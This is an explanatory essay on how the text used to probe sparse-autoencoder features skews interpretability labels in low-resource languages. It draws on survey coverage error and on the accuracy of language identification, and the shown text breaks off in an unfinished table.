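# How the probe dataset biases what interpretability finds in low-resource languages

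## How features in a language model are found and labelled

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained neural network, such as a large language model, as it turns input into output. In much of this work, researchers run a large body of text, called the probe dataset, through the model, note which passages activate a given internal component, and read those passages for what they have in common. The probe dataset is often a public corpus that was easy to get, and it need not be the text the model was trained on. This works reasonably well for English. Low-resource languages have little usable digital text, however many people speak them, and the available text is often repetitive, machine-made or partly in another language. A pattern that researchers attribute to the model may therefore come from the text.

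Suppose a bot wrote most of the articles in a small language's online encyclopedia by filling in one template: "X is a village in Y district, and in 2011 it had Z inhabitants." A researcher runs the encyclopedia through a model and looks up the ten passages on which some component is most active. All ten are village stubs. A second model, asked what the passages have in common, would probably write "population figures for villages". That could be right, but the component could just as well respond to numbers, place names, the case ending that this language uses for "in", or the opening of any encyclopedia article. These always occur together in the template, so the ten passages can't be used to tell which explanation is right, and neither could ten more stubs.

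### Activations, features and the sparse autoencoder

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it represents each token as a long list of numbers called the activation vector. Early work tried to interpret the individual entries in this list, called neurons, but most neurons are active in largely unrelated contexts. Much current research therefore looks for features, which are directions in the space of activations. Each direction is a weighted combination of many neurons, and researchers hope it corresponds to a single concept.

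A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that finds such directions. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, define it by two equations, one for the encoder and one for the decoder:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector, with $n$ entries. The encoder turns it into $f(x)$, which has $M$ entries, one for each feature, where $M$ is much larger than $n$. The decoder holds a dictionary of $M$ directions, the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$. It multiplies each direction by the corresponding feature's value and adds the results to get $\hat{x}$, which should be close to $x$.

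With so many features available, copying $x$ would be easy and would explain nothing. The useful constraint is sparsity: on any one token nearly all the entries of $f(x)$ have to be zero. Training enforces this by minimising

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0,$$

the squared error of the reconstruction plus a charge of $\lambda$ for every feature that is active. (McDougall and colleagues mostly use a variant that charges for straying from a target number of active features.) Their SAEs have dictionaries of about 16,000 to a million features, with targets between 10 and 150 active on a token.

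The function $\sigma$ determines which features count as active. In these SAEs it is the JumpReLU, which leaves a value $z$ unchanged if it exceeds a threshold $\theta$ and otherwise sets it to zero. Each feature has its own learned threshold. With $\theta = 1$, a value of 1.3 stays 1.3 and a value of 0.9 becomes 0. A feature is therefore inactive whether it didn't respond at all or fell just short of its threshold. This affects comparisons that count active features in each language, because a feature that responds slightly more weakly in one language than in another can be counted as inactive in the first and active in the second.

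### From activations to a label

An SAE produces directions that are numbered but not labelled. People can't read enough passages to label a million of them, so language models do it. The method goes back to *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), which applied it to neurons before SAEs became common. GPT-4 wrote and scored a description for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. When OpenAI announced the work, it reported that the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly and that somewhat over 1,000 neurons had descriptions scoring at least 0.8. It also warned that even a high-scoring description might do very badly on text unlike the text it was based on, because it only describes a correlation.

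*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduces an open pipeline that does the same for SAE features.

1. Run the probe dataset through the model and pass the activations to the SAE. Paulo and colleagues used ten million tokens of RedPajama-v2, a large web corpus, cut into stretches of 256 tokens.
2. Store where each feature was active and how strongly.
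3. Choose example passages for each feature. The common choice is the top-activating examples, those on which it reaches its highest values.
4. Show the examples to a language model, with the active tokens marked, and ask for a short description of what they share. This is the feature label. Paulo and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B forty examples of 32 tokens each.
5. Give the label to a model that has not seen the activations, have it predict where the feature is active in other passages, and compare the predictions with the stored values.

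EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline, put the cost of labelling 1.5 million features with it at about $1,300, compared with roughly $200,000 for earlier methods.

The probe dataset is used in the first step, and every later step depends on it. A feature that is never active on the chosen text gets no examples and so no label. For an SAE with 131,000 features on Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of the features never activated on ten million tokens of RedPajama-v2. The figure fell to 1% when they switched to the Pile, another large corpus that is closer to the SAE's training data. Using short stretches of text also left some features inactive. With stretches of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the SAE, only 5% never activated.

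The third step causes less obvious problems. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based only on top-activating examples were concise and specific and described those examples well, but missed much of what the feature did at lower strengths. Labels based on examples from the whole range of activation covered more of the feature's behaviour, but were sometimes too vague to be informative. They note that testing the narrow labels only on the strongest examples, as earlier work tended to do, would hide their weakness. In the encyclopedia case, wider sampling would help only if some of the weaker examples came from outside the template.

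In one test of about 500 features, it made little difference to the scores whether the examples came from the SAE's own training corpus or from another one. This is reassuring for a typical feature, but the result is an average. A feature that is active mainly in a low-resource language could score much worse without noticeably changing that average.

### What the scores measure

There are several ways of carrying out the fifth step, and they reward different things.

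The simulation score is Bills and colleagues' original method for scoring labels. A scoring model uses the label to predict how strongly the feature activates on each token of a passage. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and true activations, so 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that the label doesn't help predict them. The method takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually apply it to only a few passages, some top-activating and some random.

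Detection is cruder than simulation and takes less compute. The scoring model is given some passages where the feature is active and some where it isn't, and predicts which are which using only the label. With equal numbers of each, guessing gives 50% accuracy. Fuzzing tests the label on individual tokens. Some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scoring model predicts whether the feature was active on them. A label that names the right words but not the contexts in which they activate the feature can score well on fuzzing and badly on detection, so Paulo and colleagues recommend using both. They also had people rate 81 labels, and fuzzing agreed best with the human ratings (a rank correlation of 0.69, against 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection).

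Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) report ordinary scores in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*. Their labels for features active mainly in a single language had median scores of 0.75 on detection and 0.76 on fuzzing. Precision averaged 0.85 and recall 0.64, so the scoring model was usually right when it predicted activity but missed more than a third of the real cases.

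None of these scores would reveal the error caused by the village stubs, because the test passages come from the same encyclopedia as the examples and also contain too many stubs. Suppose the component in the invented case responds to the ending that means "in", but its label is "population figures for villages". The researcher tests the label on 100 passages where the component is active, 90 of them stubs, and 100 where it is inactive, none of them stubs. Using the label, the scoring model correctly identifies the 90 stubs as active, misses the other 10 active passages, and correctly rejects all 100 inactive ones. The wrong label therefore gets a detection score of 95% (190 out of 200).

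### Three bodies of text

A feature label depends on three collections of text: the text the model was trained on, the text used to generate the activations the SAE was trained on, and the text that supplied the labelling model's examples. Two of these are sometimes the same, but they don't have to be.

Gemma Scope 2, a set of SAEs and related tools for Google's Gemma 3 models, is a well-documented example. Google DeepMind (2025) released it on 19 December 2025, with an announcement that illustrates it with a feature for online scams and fraudulent emails. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the training data ranged from 2 trillion tokens for the smallest model in the report to 14 trillion for the largest, including images. It содержed more multilingual material than Gemma 2's data and was adjusted to correct for the imbalance between languages. McDougall and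 colleagues trained the SAEs for the pretrained models on text from the same distribution. For the instruction-tuned models, which hold conversations, they trained the SAEs further on chats that combined user prompts from two public datasets, OpenAssistant (oasst1) and LMSYS-Chat-1M, with replies generated by the Gemma models.

Most users will see labels generated by Neuronpedia, a public website where people can look up, search and test features. The site hosts Gemma Scope 2, and its *Gemma Scope 2* page gave 26 January 2026 as the date by which labelling was expected to finish. Neuronpedia lists the probe text used for each feature. For a layer-16 SAE on the pretrained 27B model, it lists 392,802 prompts of 256 tokens from a version of the Pile without its copyrighted parts. For a feature of the instruction-tuned 4B model and another of the instruction-tuned 27B model, it lists 238,145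 prompts of 512 tokens from "lmsys + oasst1".

| | The model learned from | The SAE learned from | The labels come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, pretrained | 14 trillion tokens, many languages, some images | Text from the same distribution | The Pile without copyrighted parts, about 100 million tokens |
| Gemma 3 27B, instruction-tuned | The same, then instruction tuning | The same distribution, then chats | LMSYS-Chat-1M and OpenAssistant, about 122 million tokens |
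| Llama 3.2 1B, as studied by Andrylie and colleagues | Meta's mix, with eight officially supported languages and others | RedPajama-v2 | Three multilingual test collections, 40,000 to 120,000 tokens per language |

For the pretrained model, Neuronpedia based its labels on text from the Pile rather than the text the SAE was trained on, presumably because Google's pretraining text isn't public. The Pile is about 97% English, so a hundred million tokens of it may include only a few million in all other languages combined. The SAE's training text was far more multilingual. If the SAE learned a feature for a low-resource language, the feature's strongest examples on Neuronpedia would have to come from the little text the Pile has in that language, or from English text that happens to activate it.

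The chat data match better, at least in name, but they are still mostly in large languages. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) detected 154 languages in its million conversations, the most common being English, Portuguese, Russian, Chinese and Spanish. *Whose Facts Count?* (Zahra, Sk. and Chung, 2026) found that 76.3% of a sample of 600 was in English. The other languages, about 150 in all, share what remains after the top five. The data also contain templates. When Zheng and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the English conversations into twenty topics, two topics contained many near-copies of the same message, which they suspect were submitted by script.

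This kind of repetition also affects the labels. Neuronpedia's recipe for Gemma Scope 2 gives the labelling model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 24 tokens around each activation peak and the ten output tokens that the feature most promotes. For one component of the instruction-tuned 27B model, taken from a transcoder (a close relative of the SAE), Neuronpedia displays several hundred words of the labelling model's unfinished working in place of a label. The ten peaks fell on "locked" four times, on "time" twice, and once each on "Lookout", "alan", "something" and "DIAG". The "locked" sentence recurs, and both cases of "time" come from lines of a logging script, so the ten examples provide fewer than ten separate pieces of evidence. Six of the ten promoted tokens were fragments in Arabic script, and "alan" was part of a transliterated Arabic greeting. The labelling model's working dismissed the promoted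 tokens as possibly misleading and returned to the English examples. That may have been right, since such lists can be noisy, but better Arabic examples would have provided a way to check them.

The Llama study in the table shows another way the third collection can affect the findings. Andrylie and colleagues kept only features that were active in at least 98% of the examples for some language, which should exclude features tied to one style of writing. Yet one of their English features has a label about filler words, hesitations and question-and-answer talk. Its examples include a piece of transcribed speech from XNLI, one of the three collections, that begins "yeah yeah". If the feature is active on nearly all the English in the study, the label can't describe everything it responds to, though it may describe where the feature is strongest.

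An interpretability score also applies only to the labels and text used to compute it. McDougall and colleagues computed their scores for Gemma Scope 2 by having a model write labels and test them on sequences from the pretraining distribution. Those scores don't show whether the labels Neuronpedia later wrote from other text are accurate, and the Neuronpedia entries described above are marked "No Scores".

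### Why low-resource languages are the hard case

More text can usually make up for a poor batch of examples in English, but in a low-resource language there may be no more text, and some of what exists is labelled as the wrong language. *GlotLID* (Kargaran, Imani and colleagues, 2023) introduces a tool that identifies 1,665 languages. It reports that smaller languages are difficult because their corpora have incorrect metadata, text leaks in from high-resource languages, and close relatives are hard to separate. A probe dataset built from such corpora inherits these problems, along with boilerplate such as stub articles about villages.

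Survey researchers have long faced similar problems, and two of their concepts apply here. Coverage concerns who or what is missing from a sample, and it can be used to compare the probe dataset with the text it should represent. Measurement invariance means that the same underlying quantity produces the same distribution of readings in every group. Testing for it shows whether a label written from English passages still holds in Amharic or Quechua.

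## Deciding which text the probe dataset should stand for

Survey designers first have to define the target population, the whole group about which the conclusions should hold. To measure employment among people aged 15 or over in a country, for instance, they must decide how long someone must have lived there to count, whether to include prisoners and soldiers, and which year the answer is for. Lepkowski gives these examples in *Non-observation error in household surveys in developing countries*. For a probe dataset, the target population is a body of text. A claim that a feature responds to negation in Amharic covers a great deal of Amharic that nobody has run through the model, and it may be true of only some of it.

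### Target population, frame and sample

Surveys usually draw from a frame, the collection that is available, rather than directly from the target population. A frame might be a telephone list or a police register of addresses. For text, a typical frame would be all the pages in a web crawl that a language identification (LID) tool has tagged as Amharic. The sample is what the researcher takes from the frame, perhaps ten million tokens.

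Coverage error is the error that arises because the frame and the target population don't match. In undercoverage the frame omits part of the target: Amharic in private messages, say, or on pages that the tool tagged as Tigrinya, a related language in the same script. In overcoverage the frame contains things from outside the target, such as Tigrinya pages tagged as Amharic. (Usage varies. The University of Michigan's *Coverage error*, a glossary entry, calls outsiders "out-of-scope" and keeps "overcoverage" for units that appear in the frame more than once.)

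A single mislabelled web page can cause both errors. If a Tigrinya page is labelled as Amharic, the Tigrinya frame lacks it and the Amharic frame wrongly includes it. The page is like a person recorded at the wrong address in a census. *A Total Statistical Error Framework for Comparing Census Data Collection Methods* (2026) counts a person as free from error only if the census captured them and put them at the right address.

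Undercoverage tends to be worse for some groups than others. The US Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Survey Coverage* (1990) put it at 23% for Hispanic males aged 14 and over in the Current Population Survey, a large household survey. Lepkowski describes surveys that deliberately leave out people who speak none of a country's major languages, because translators and interviewers cost too much.

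Sampling error arises because the researcher uses only part of the frame, so two random samples of 1,000 passages will give slightly different results. It shrinks as the samples grow and disappears when the researcher uses the whole frame. Coverage error stays the same, because the missing text was never in the frame. Sen, Flöck and colleagues (2019) point out in *TED-On* that researchers who study an online platform can often collect all of it, in effect a census. Researchers working on low-resource languages often take every page too, because there is so little text. This removes the sampling error but still leaves out speakers who aren't online. Survey researchers learned this from web surveys, where, as *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026) notes, very large samples can still have selection error.

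Both kinds of error are part of total survey error, a framework that tries to account for everything that can separate a survey's estimate from the truth. Its representation side covers coverage, sampling and nonresponse. Its measurement side covers whether the questions capture what they should, which includes measurement invariance. Groves and Lyberg (2010), in *Total survey error*, concede that most surveys never estimate all the components, and see the framework's lasting value at the design stage, which for a probe dataset comes before anyone downloads a corpus.

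### Four populations for one language

A claim about a feature "in" a language could refer to at least four bodies of text. The invented encyclopedia of village stubs represents some of them much better than others.

| Target population | A claim that needs it | The stub encyclopedia as probe dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the speakers write | "This feature tracks place names in the language" | Poor, since hardly anyone writes like the template |
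| The language's web text | "This feature is active on 2% of the language's web pages" | Partly suitable if stubs make up much of that web, but it lacks news sites and forums |
| What users send to the model | "A monitor built on this feature will catch scams in the language" | Poor, since users don't send village stubs |
| What the model learned from | "The model acquired this feature from text like this" | Possibly good |

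The last row is less obvious than the others. If the encyclopedia supplied most of the model's training text in that language, a feature for the stub template would be a real part of the model, and a researcher who removed the stubs from the probe dataset would miss it. The same researcher would need quite different text to test whether a scam monitor works. So it is incomplete to call a probe dataset "representative" without saying what it represents.

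Users' messages are a difficult target because they depend on the model. Users who get poor answers in Quechua may switch to Spanish, and the logs will then contain less Quechua than those users would write to a better model. Sen and colleagues describe a similar effect on social media, where a platform's norms can discourage some users from posting anything relevant, which makes them indistinguishable in the data from people who never joined.

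The population also needs a unit. Sen and colleagues distinguish traces, such as posts and clicks, from the users who leave them, and warn against treating a number of traces as the same number of people. The bot that wrote the stubs outweighs all the human contributors together if the unit is the article, but counts once or not at all if the unit is the writer. The amount of text seems the natural choice for a claim about training data, but I expect most linguists would prefer the person for a claim about what speakers write.

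### Common Crawl as a frame

The usual starting point for web text is Common Crawl, an organisation that publishes regular archives of web pages. It wants the archive to represent the open web in language, community and culture (Skrenta, 2026, *Q2 2026 Update*). English is the main language of 40–45% of HTML pages in recent crawls, according to Common Crawl statistics reported in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026). No other language exceeds about 7%. Russian is the main language of 6–7% of pages, and Serbian of 0.2–0.27%.

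Common Crawl's published language table omits many smaller languages. It relies on a detector called CLD2, which can identify 160 languages, and counts only the main language of each HTML page. GlotLID, the tool mentioned earlier, distinguishes 1,665, so more than 1,500 languages have no row in the table. Their pages can only be counted under another language or as unidentified.

The organisation is trying to improve this. Vaughan, an engineer there, reports that 67 people have contributed over 4,700 addresses in languages other than English, which the crawler now uses as starting points. That is a tiny number for a crawl of the whole web, but it could be a large addition for a language with a few dozen websites.

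Even a perfect table would give only the share of the web that is in Serbian. To judge coverage, an auditor needs to know how much of what Serbian speakers write is on the web, and which kinds of writing are missing.

### How far a gap shifts the result

Lepkowski gives a formula for the damage. Let $w$ be the share of the target population that the frame leaves out, $\bar{Y}_c$ the average of some quantity in the covered part and $\bar{Y}_{nc}$ its average in the part not covered. The true average is

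$$\bar{Y} = (1-w)\,\bar{Y}_c + w\,\bar{Y}_{nc}.$$

A study that sees only the covered part estimates $\bar{Y}_c$ instead, so its bias is

$$\bar{Y}_c - \bar{Y} = w\,(\bar{Y}_c - \bar{Y}_{nc}).$$

The bias is the share of text that the frame misses, multiplied by the difference between the averages for covered and missed text. It is small if the frame misses little text or if the two averages are close.

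In an invented example, a language has two varieties, and the probe dataset contains only the one used in newspapers. The other makes up 40% of what people write. A feature labelled "negation" is active on 90% of the passages that contain negation in the newspaper variety and 50% in the other. An audit using the probe dataset would therefore find a recall of 0.90. Recall across both varieties is 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.74, so the audit overstates it by 0.4 × (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.16.

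Adding more newspaper text makes the wrong estimate look much more certain. The 95% confidence interval around 0.90 runs from about 0.84 to 0.96 with 100 random passages, and from 0.894 to 0.906 with 10,000. The true value is outside both intervals.

A small sample of the missing variety would help far more. If the researcher knows the 40% share and tests 100 passages from the other variety, the combined estimate will usually fall within about 0.04 of the truth. Lepkowski describes a similar choice in a country with 40 languages, where translating a questionnaire into five of them reaches 80% of the population. The designers can pay for a sixth translation, which reaches another 3%, or for more visits to households where nobody was at home.

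Even if nobody can test the other variety, its activation rate must lie between 0 and 1, which limits what the overall rate can be. With 40% uncovered, the true overall rate is between 0.54 (if the feature never responds in the missing variety) and 0.94 (if it always does). This range is not much use for deciding whether to rely on a label, but it is more accurate than reporting 0.90.

People write Serbian in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and software can convert one into the other without changing a word. Karne took features of Gemma 3 27B that had labels describing content and were active on a sentence in both English and Russian, and checked whether they were also active on the same sentence in Serbian. At layer 53, late in the network, they were active in 74.4% of cases in Latin script and 65.4% in Cyrillic. Karne cites a 2016 estimate that Serbian usage is about 70% Latin. If that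 split is right and the test sentences are typical, the rate for Serbian as a whole is 71.7%.

| Probe dataset | Share not covered | Reported rate at layer 53 | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin script only | 0.30 | 0.744 | +0.027 |
| Cyrillic script only | 0.70 | 0.654 | −0.063 |

At layer 16 the two scripts differ by only half a percentage point, so leaving out either one would bias the result by less than 0.004, even though the missing text is the same as before. Lepkowski concludes more generally that this kind of error belongs to each characteristic and statistic rather than to the survey as a whole. A probe dataset can therefore be good enough for one feature and misleading for another in the same model.

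### Features that the text never reaches

Features that are never active on the probe dataset go unlabelled, so any statistic computed from the labels leaves them out.

How likely this is depends on how much of the language the dataset contains. If a researcher drew 100 million tokens from the web in proportion to Common Crawl's page shares, Serbian, at 0.2%, would get about 200,000 tokens. This estimate is rough because pages differ in length. A feature for a construction that occurs once in 10,000 tokens of Serbian, and in no other language, would be active about 20 times, which is enough to fill a set of ten examples. For a similar feature in a language with a hundredth of Serbian's share, the expected number is 0.2. If the occurrences are independent, the chance that it is active even once is $1 - e^{-0.2}$, or about 18%. To expect ten examples, the researcher would need five billion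 tokens drawn in the same way, or 100,000 tokens from the language itself.

A label with no evidence behind it is harder to notice than a missing label. To choose training examples for other models, Swift and Psounis (2026), in *Follow the Features*, ranked the 65,536 features of a Gemma Scope 2 SAE by how strongly and consistently they were active on two instruction datasets. The same four features ranked highest on both. When they looked these up on Neuronpedia, they found no recorded activations for three of them. One of the three also had no description. The other two were described as "possessive 's" and "quotation marks followed by numbers", with no examples to check the descriptions against. The fourth was described as "numbers after quotes" and had examples, but these peaked on spaces before numbers and on the apostrophes in "Let's" and "It's".

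I doubt that the probe text caused these particular gaps. Features this active on two instruction datasets should also be active on Neuronpedia's chats, so its records are probably incomplete. For someone who wants to rely on the label, though, the effect is the same as if the feature had never been active.

Swift and Psounis also compared the two rankings at different cutoffs. The top ten features were identical, but the top 200 overlapped by only 26.5%. The overlap rose to 64.3% for the top 1,000, and the correlation over all features was 0.91. So a few features rank highest with either dataset, but below them the choice of text affects which features look important. Both datasets consisted of instructions and replies, and I expect less agreement between, say, instructions and village stubs.

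### Earlier uses of the framework on data

Social scientists have adapted total survey error to digital traces, which nobody collected for research, in a framework called TED-On. Several of its error types have close equivalents in probe datasets. Platform coverage error is the mismatch between the people a researcher wants to describe and the people on the platform. Trace selection error comes from the query, as when a search for "Trump" returns posts about Melania Trump and card games but misses posts that only mention "the president". Platform affordances error comes from the platform's rules and design, such as Twitter's limit of 280 characters. For a probe dataset, the encyclopedia is the platform, the language tag is the query, and the house style for articles is an affordance.

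Sen and colleagues also note that researchers can usually filter out irrelevant material later, but can't recover what a query missed without collecting the data again. For the same reason, overcoverage in a probe dataset is often easier to fix than undercoverage.

In *Total Error Sheets for Datasets (TES-D)*, Fröhling, Sen and colleagues (2023) turned TED-On into a form with 42 questions. Dataset makers use it to describe the target population, how they handled subpopulations, what they know about the platform's users, and which groups their selection criteria systematically leave out. They also state whether the dataset includes the information needed to adjust results to the target population, for example by reweighting. Neuronpedia's entries give a dataset's name and the number and length of the prompts, which would answer very few of these questions. Fröhling and colleagues planned to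 survey people before and after they used the form, but don't yet report whether it leads to better datasets.

Two adaptations from 2026 deal with language models directly. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) divides the variation in evaluation scores among its sources. On 141 safety questions, the choice of judge model accounted for 43.8% of the variance and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%. By design, the method assesses reliability but not whether the questions cover the subject, which requires outside data. Likewise, rerunning a labelling pipeline with other prompts and labelling models would show how much the labels vary, but wouldn't reveal text missing from every run.

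A measure developed for simulated survey respondents might work better. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes Kumagae and Kaneko's respondent coverage gap, which is meant to find real people whom a set of simulated respondents fails to represent. It measures the distance from each real respondent's answers to the nearest simulated set of answers, relative to the distances between real people. All six language models they tested left some people uncovered. One could try the same with text by taking a few hundred real passages by speakers of the language and measuring how far each is from its nearest neighbour in the probe dataset. This would need only a small sample from the target population, but it would also need a measure of distance that works in the language.

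### Whether text has a population at all

These ideas come from a field that counts people, and a sceptic could object that text is different. A census comes close to listing a country's residents, but nobody can list everything written in Amharic. New sentences appear constantly, and it is unclear whether machine translations or stub articles written by bots should be on the list. Without a list there are no inclusion probabilities, the known chances of selection that connect a probability survey to its target. Coverage can't be checked either. The US Census Bureau's *Coverage Rates Definitions* describes a coverage rate as a survey's population estimate divided by an independent one, and no independent estimate exists for the writing of most languages.

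I think this is right about the statistics. It means that $w$ and $\bar{Y}_{nc}$ will usually be guesses, so the formula will give a plausible range more often than a measured bias. But surveys of people are similar. Lepkowski says that in most of them, neither the uncovered share nor the difference is known.

Despite this objection, a claim about a feature still refers to some population of text. "This feature tracks negation in Amharic" covers passages that nobody has tested, so some set of passages must make it true or false. If the researcher doesn't name the set, readers will probably assume the broadest one. Lepkowski warns of this problem in surveys that skip prisons and other institutions and then report on "the population". The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology blames vague definitions for many flawed sampling frames, and suggests that researchers write down what they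 are not studying as well as what they are.

The committee also lists an easier option, which is to define the target population to match the frame. A researcher whose Amharic text comes from only ten news sites can report that the feature is active on 90% of the negated sentences on those sites. Someone with Amharic chat logs can then test whether the result holds in those logs.

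## Checking that the text is in the language it claims

A web crawl doesn't come sorted by language, so corpus builders use software to label the pages. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) describe a typical case in *FineWeb2*. They took 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, set aside the roughly 40% of documents that one identifier recognised as English, and ran a second identifier, GlotLID, on the rest. GlotLID gave each document one label and a confidence score, and they dropped documents that scored below a threshold set separately for each language. After deduplication and more filtering, this left corpora for 1,868 combinations of language and script. Researchers who need Somali or Uyghur text for a probe dataset will often start from a corpus like this.

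GlotLID breaks a text into words and short runs of characters, combines their learned vectors, and converts the result into a probability for every language on its list. This is fast enough to run on billions of pages. Its list is much longer than CLD2's, but a page in an unlisted language still gets another language's label unless the confidence score is low enough to exclude it.

In *Language ID in the Wild* (2020), Caswell, Breiner and colleagues at Google trained a language identifier for 224 languages that did very well on held-out test text, then ran it on about 100 billion documents. People who knew the languages judged samples of the output, and in the median corpus only about 5% of the sentences were in the right language. Half of the Oromo corpus consisted of English sentences containing "essay" at least three times, because "ess" and "essa" are very common letter sequences in Oromo.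 Identifiers have improved since then, but rare languages are still at a statistical disadvantage.

### Why rare languages get the worst corpora

Precision is the share of the pages with a given label that are really in that language. It depends on three quantities: the language's share of all pages ($x$), the share of its pages that get the right label (recall, $r$), and the share of all other pages that get this label by mistake (the false positive rate, $f$). By Bayes' rule,

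$$\text{precision} = \frac{x\,r}{x\,r + (1-x)\,f}.$$

The contamination rate $m$, the share of the corpus that is in the wrong language, is one minus the precision.

*CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) reports an average false positive rate of 0.006% for GlotLID. If its recall is 90% and a language makes up 20,000 of a billion pages (0.002%), GlotLID finds 18,000 of them but also mislabels about 60,000 pages from other languages. Its precision is then 23%, meaning that only 18,000 of the 78,000 pages it labels as that language are correct. For a language with a hundred times as many pages, GlotLID would find 1.8 million and mislabel about the same 60,000, so its precision would be 97%.

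| Share of all pages | Real pages found, per billion | Precision with 60,000 false pages | Precision with 400,000 false pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002% | 18,000 | 23% | 4% |
| 0.02% | 180,000 | 75% | 31% |
| 0.2% | 1,800,000 | 97% | 82% |

A larger crawl wouldn't help, since real and false pages increase together.

The 0.006% figure is uncertain. It comes from pooled test sets that are mostly clean text, so the rate on web text is probably higher. But the test items are mostly single lines or sentences, and whole pages are easier to identify. The rate also depends on the number of languages, because each misclassified line is a false positive for only one of them, so the same errors averaged over more languages give a lower rate. Over the 76 languages that seven of the eight tested identifiers share, GlotLID's rate is 0.1%. Multiplying each rate by its number of languages gives about 8%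 in both cases, which suggests that GlotLID makes about as many mistakes overall in one case as in the other.

The third column of the table also assumes that errors are spread evenly over all languages, but some languages have far fewer. Divehi, spoken in the Maldives, has its own script, and Caswell and colleagues found that 98.8% of their unfiltered Divehi corpus was Divehi.

Nigerian Pidgin does much worse, because it shares most of its vocabulary with English. English accounts for at least 40% of pages, so an identifier that labels one English page in a thousand as Pidgin adds at least 400,000 false pages per billion. The last column shows the result. An average false positive rate would hide this problem, so Caswell and colleagues recommend also reporting how often a tool labels text in each major language as the small one. This contamination is also harder to see than stray pages in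 thirty languages, which look wrong at a glance. It may take a speaker to notice that a corpus is mostly in a closely related language.

A language identifier can also mislabel text when it has no label for that language in that script. Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenLID-v3* that half of the text labelled Bosnian in HPLT 3.0, a large web corpus, was Serbian in Latin script. The identifier used for that corpus had a Serbian label only for Cyrillic text.

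### Scores on clean text and on web text

Ortiz Suarez and colleagues built CommonLID, a benchmark for testing language identifiers on ordinary web text. More than eighty volunteers, mostly language-technology researchers, marked which lines of web pages were in languages they spoke. The benchmark has 373,230 lines in 109 language varieties, though 31 have fewer than 100 lines each.

The main measure is F1, which combines precision and recall into one score that is high only if both are. The macro average gives every language the same weight. GlotLID has a macro F1 of 68.6 on the 96 CommonLID varieties it covers, and 96.5 on 204 varieties in FLORES+, a set of professionally translated sentences from Wikimedia articles. The two sets of languages differ, so the type of text may not explain the whole gap, but all eight identifiers scored lower on CommonLID's web text than on FLORES+.

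FLORES+ consists of complete sentences in standard spelling, each in one language, but web pages also contain tags, product names and references. GlotLID labelled an English line listing Liverpool, Real Madrid and the Champions League as Banjar, a language of Borneo, and a French line about Calvin Klein websites as Northern Sotho. The human labels aren't perfect either. Annotators marked one line as Uzbek that GlotLID labelled as Uyghur. It appears to be Uyghur in Latin letters, because it uses "Xitay" for China, where Uzbek has "Xitoy". Only 12.9% of the lines had more than one annotator.

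Test scores can also be high because the tool was trained on the test text or something very similar. The language identifier pyFranc was trained on translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. It scores 95.9 on a test set made from the same translations, but 61.3 on CommonLID.

For many small languages, the Bible is the main or only source of training text, and a language identifier trained on it learns the vocabulary of scripture along with the language. In *GlotCC*, Kargaran, Yvon and Schütze (2024) found that version 3 of the GlotLID identifier had an F1 of 0.991 on held-out text from its own sources and 0.882 on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They think the religious training text is the most likely reason for the lower score.

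In *ConLID*, Foroutan, Saydaliev and colleagues (2025) tried to fix this with a training method that gives texts in the same language similar representations, whatever their subject. It raised F1 on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights by 3.2 points for low-resource languages. The gain was 5.4 points for languages with varied training text but only 1.9 for those whose only training text was the Bible, so the method can't fully make up for a lack of varied text.

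This affects what enters a corpus as well as how the tools score. In FineWeb2, 70% of the language-script pairs get more than half their documents from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. Penedo and colleagues attribute this to the shortage of other web text and to the language identifier's narrow training data. A probe dataset drawn from such a corpus could be entirely in the right language and still contain little besides Bible verses and encyclopedia articles.

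CommonLID has its own coverage problem, which Ortiz Suarez and colleagues call a key limitation. A random sample of the web would contain almost nothing in most of these languages, so they chose pages for the volunteers using three identifiers and an existing corpus that also relied on one. Text that none of these tools recognised had little chance of being included. Suppose a language has 100 pages, the tools together find 60 of them, and GlotLID finds 45. On a benchmark made from those 60, GlotLID's recall would appear to be 75% instead of 45%. Its precision could appear lower than it really is, because the sample contains many pages that one of the tools had already mislabelled.

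### Filtering by vocabulary

When a low-resource language has a large relative, Penedo and colleagues report, false positives sometimes make up more than 90% of its corpus. To remove them, they made a list of distinctive words for each language. The affinity of a word $t$ for a language $l$ is

$$\text{Affinity}(t,l) = \frac{f_{t,l}}{\sum_{l'} f_{t,l'}},$$

where $f_{t,l}$ is the number of times the word occurs in GlotLID's training text for that language. The sum in the denominator covers all languages. Words with an affinity above 0.85 go on the list, and the filter drops any document that contains none of them.

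They first used the lists to look for problems. For each of about 1,900 languages, they took 10,000 random documents and calculated what share the filter would drop, which they call the contamination score. Roughly a third of the languages scored above 10%, and they applied the filter to these. For three languages, native speakers then labelled 2,000 random documents each. (The counts in the last column follow from the published percentages.)

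| Language | Precision before | Precision after | Genuine documents kept |
|---|---|---|---|
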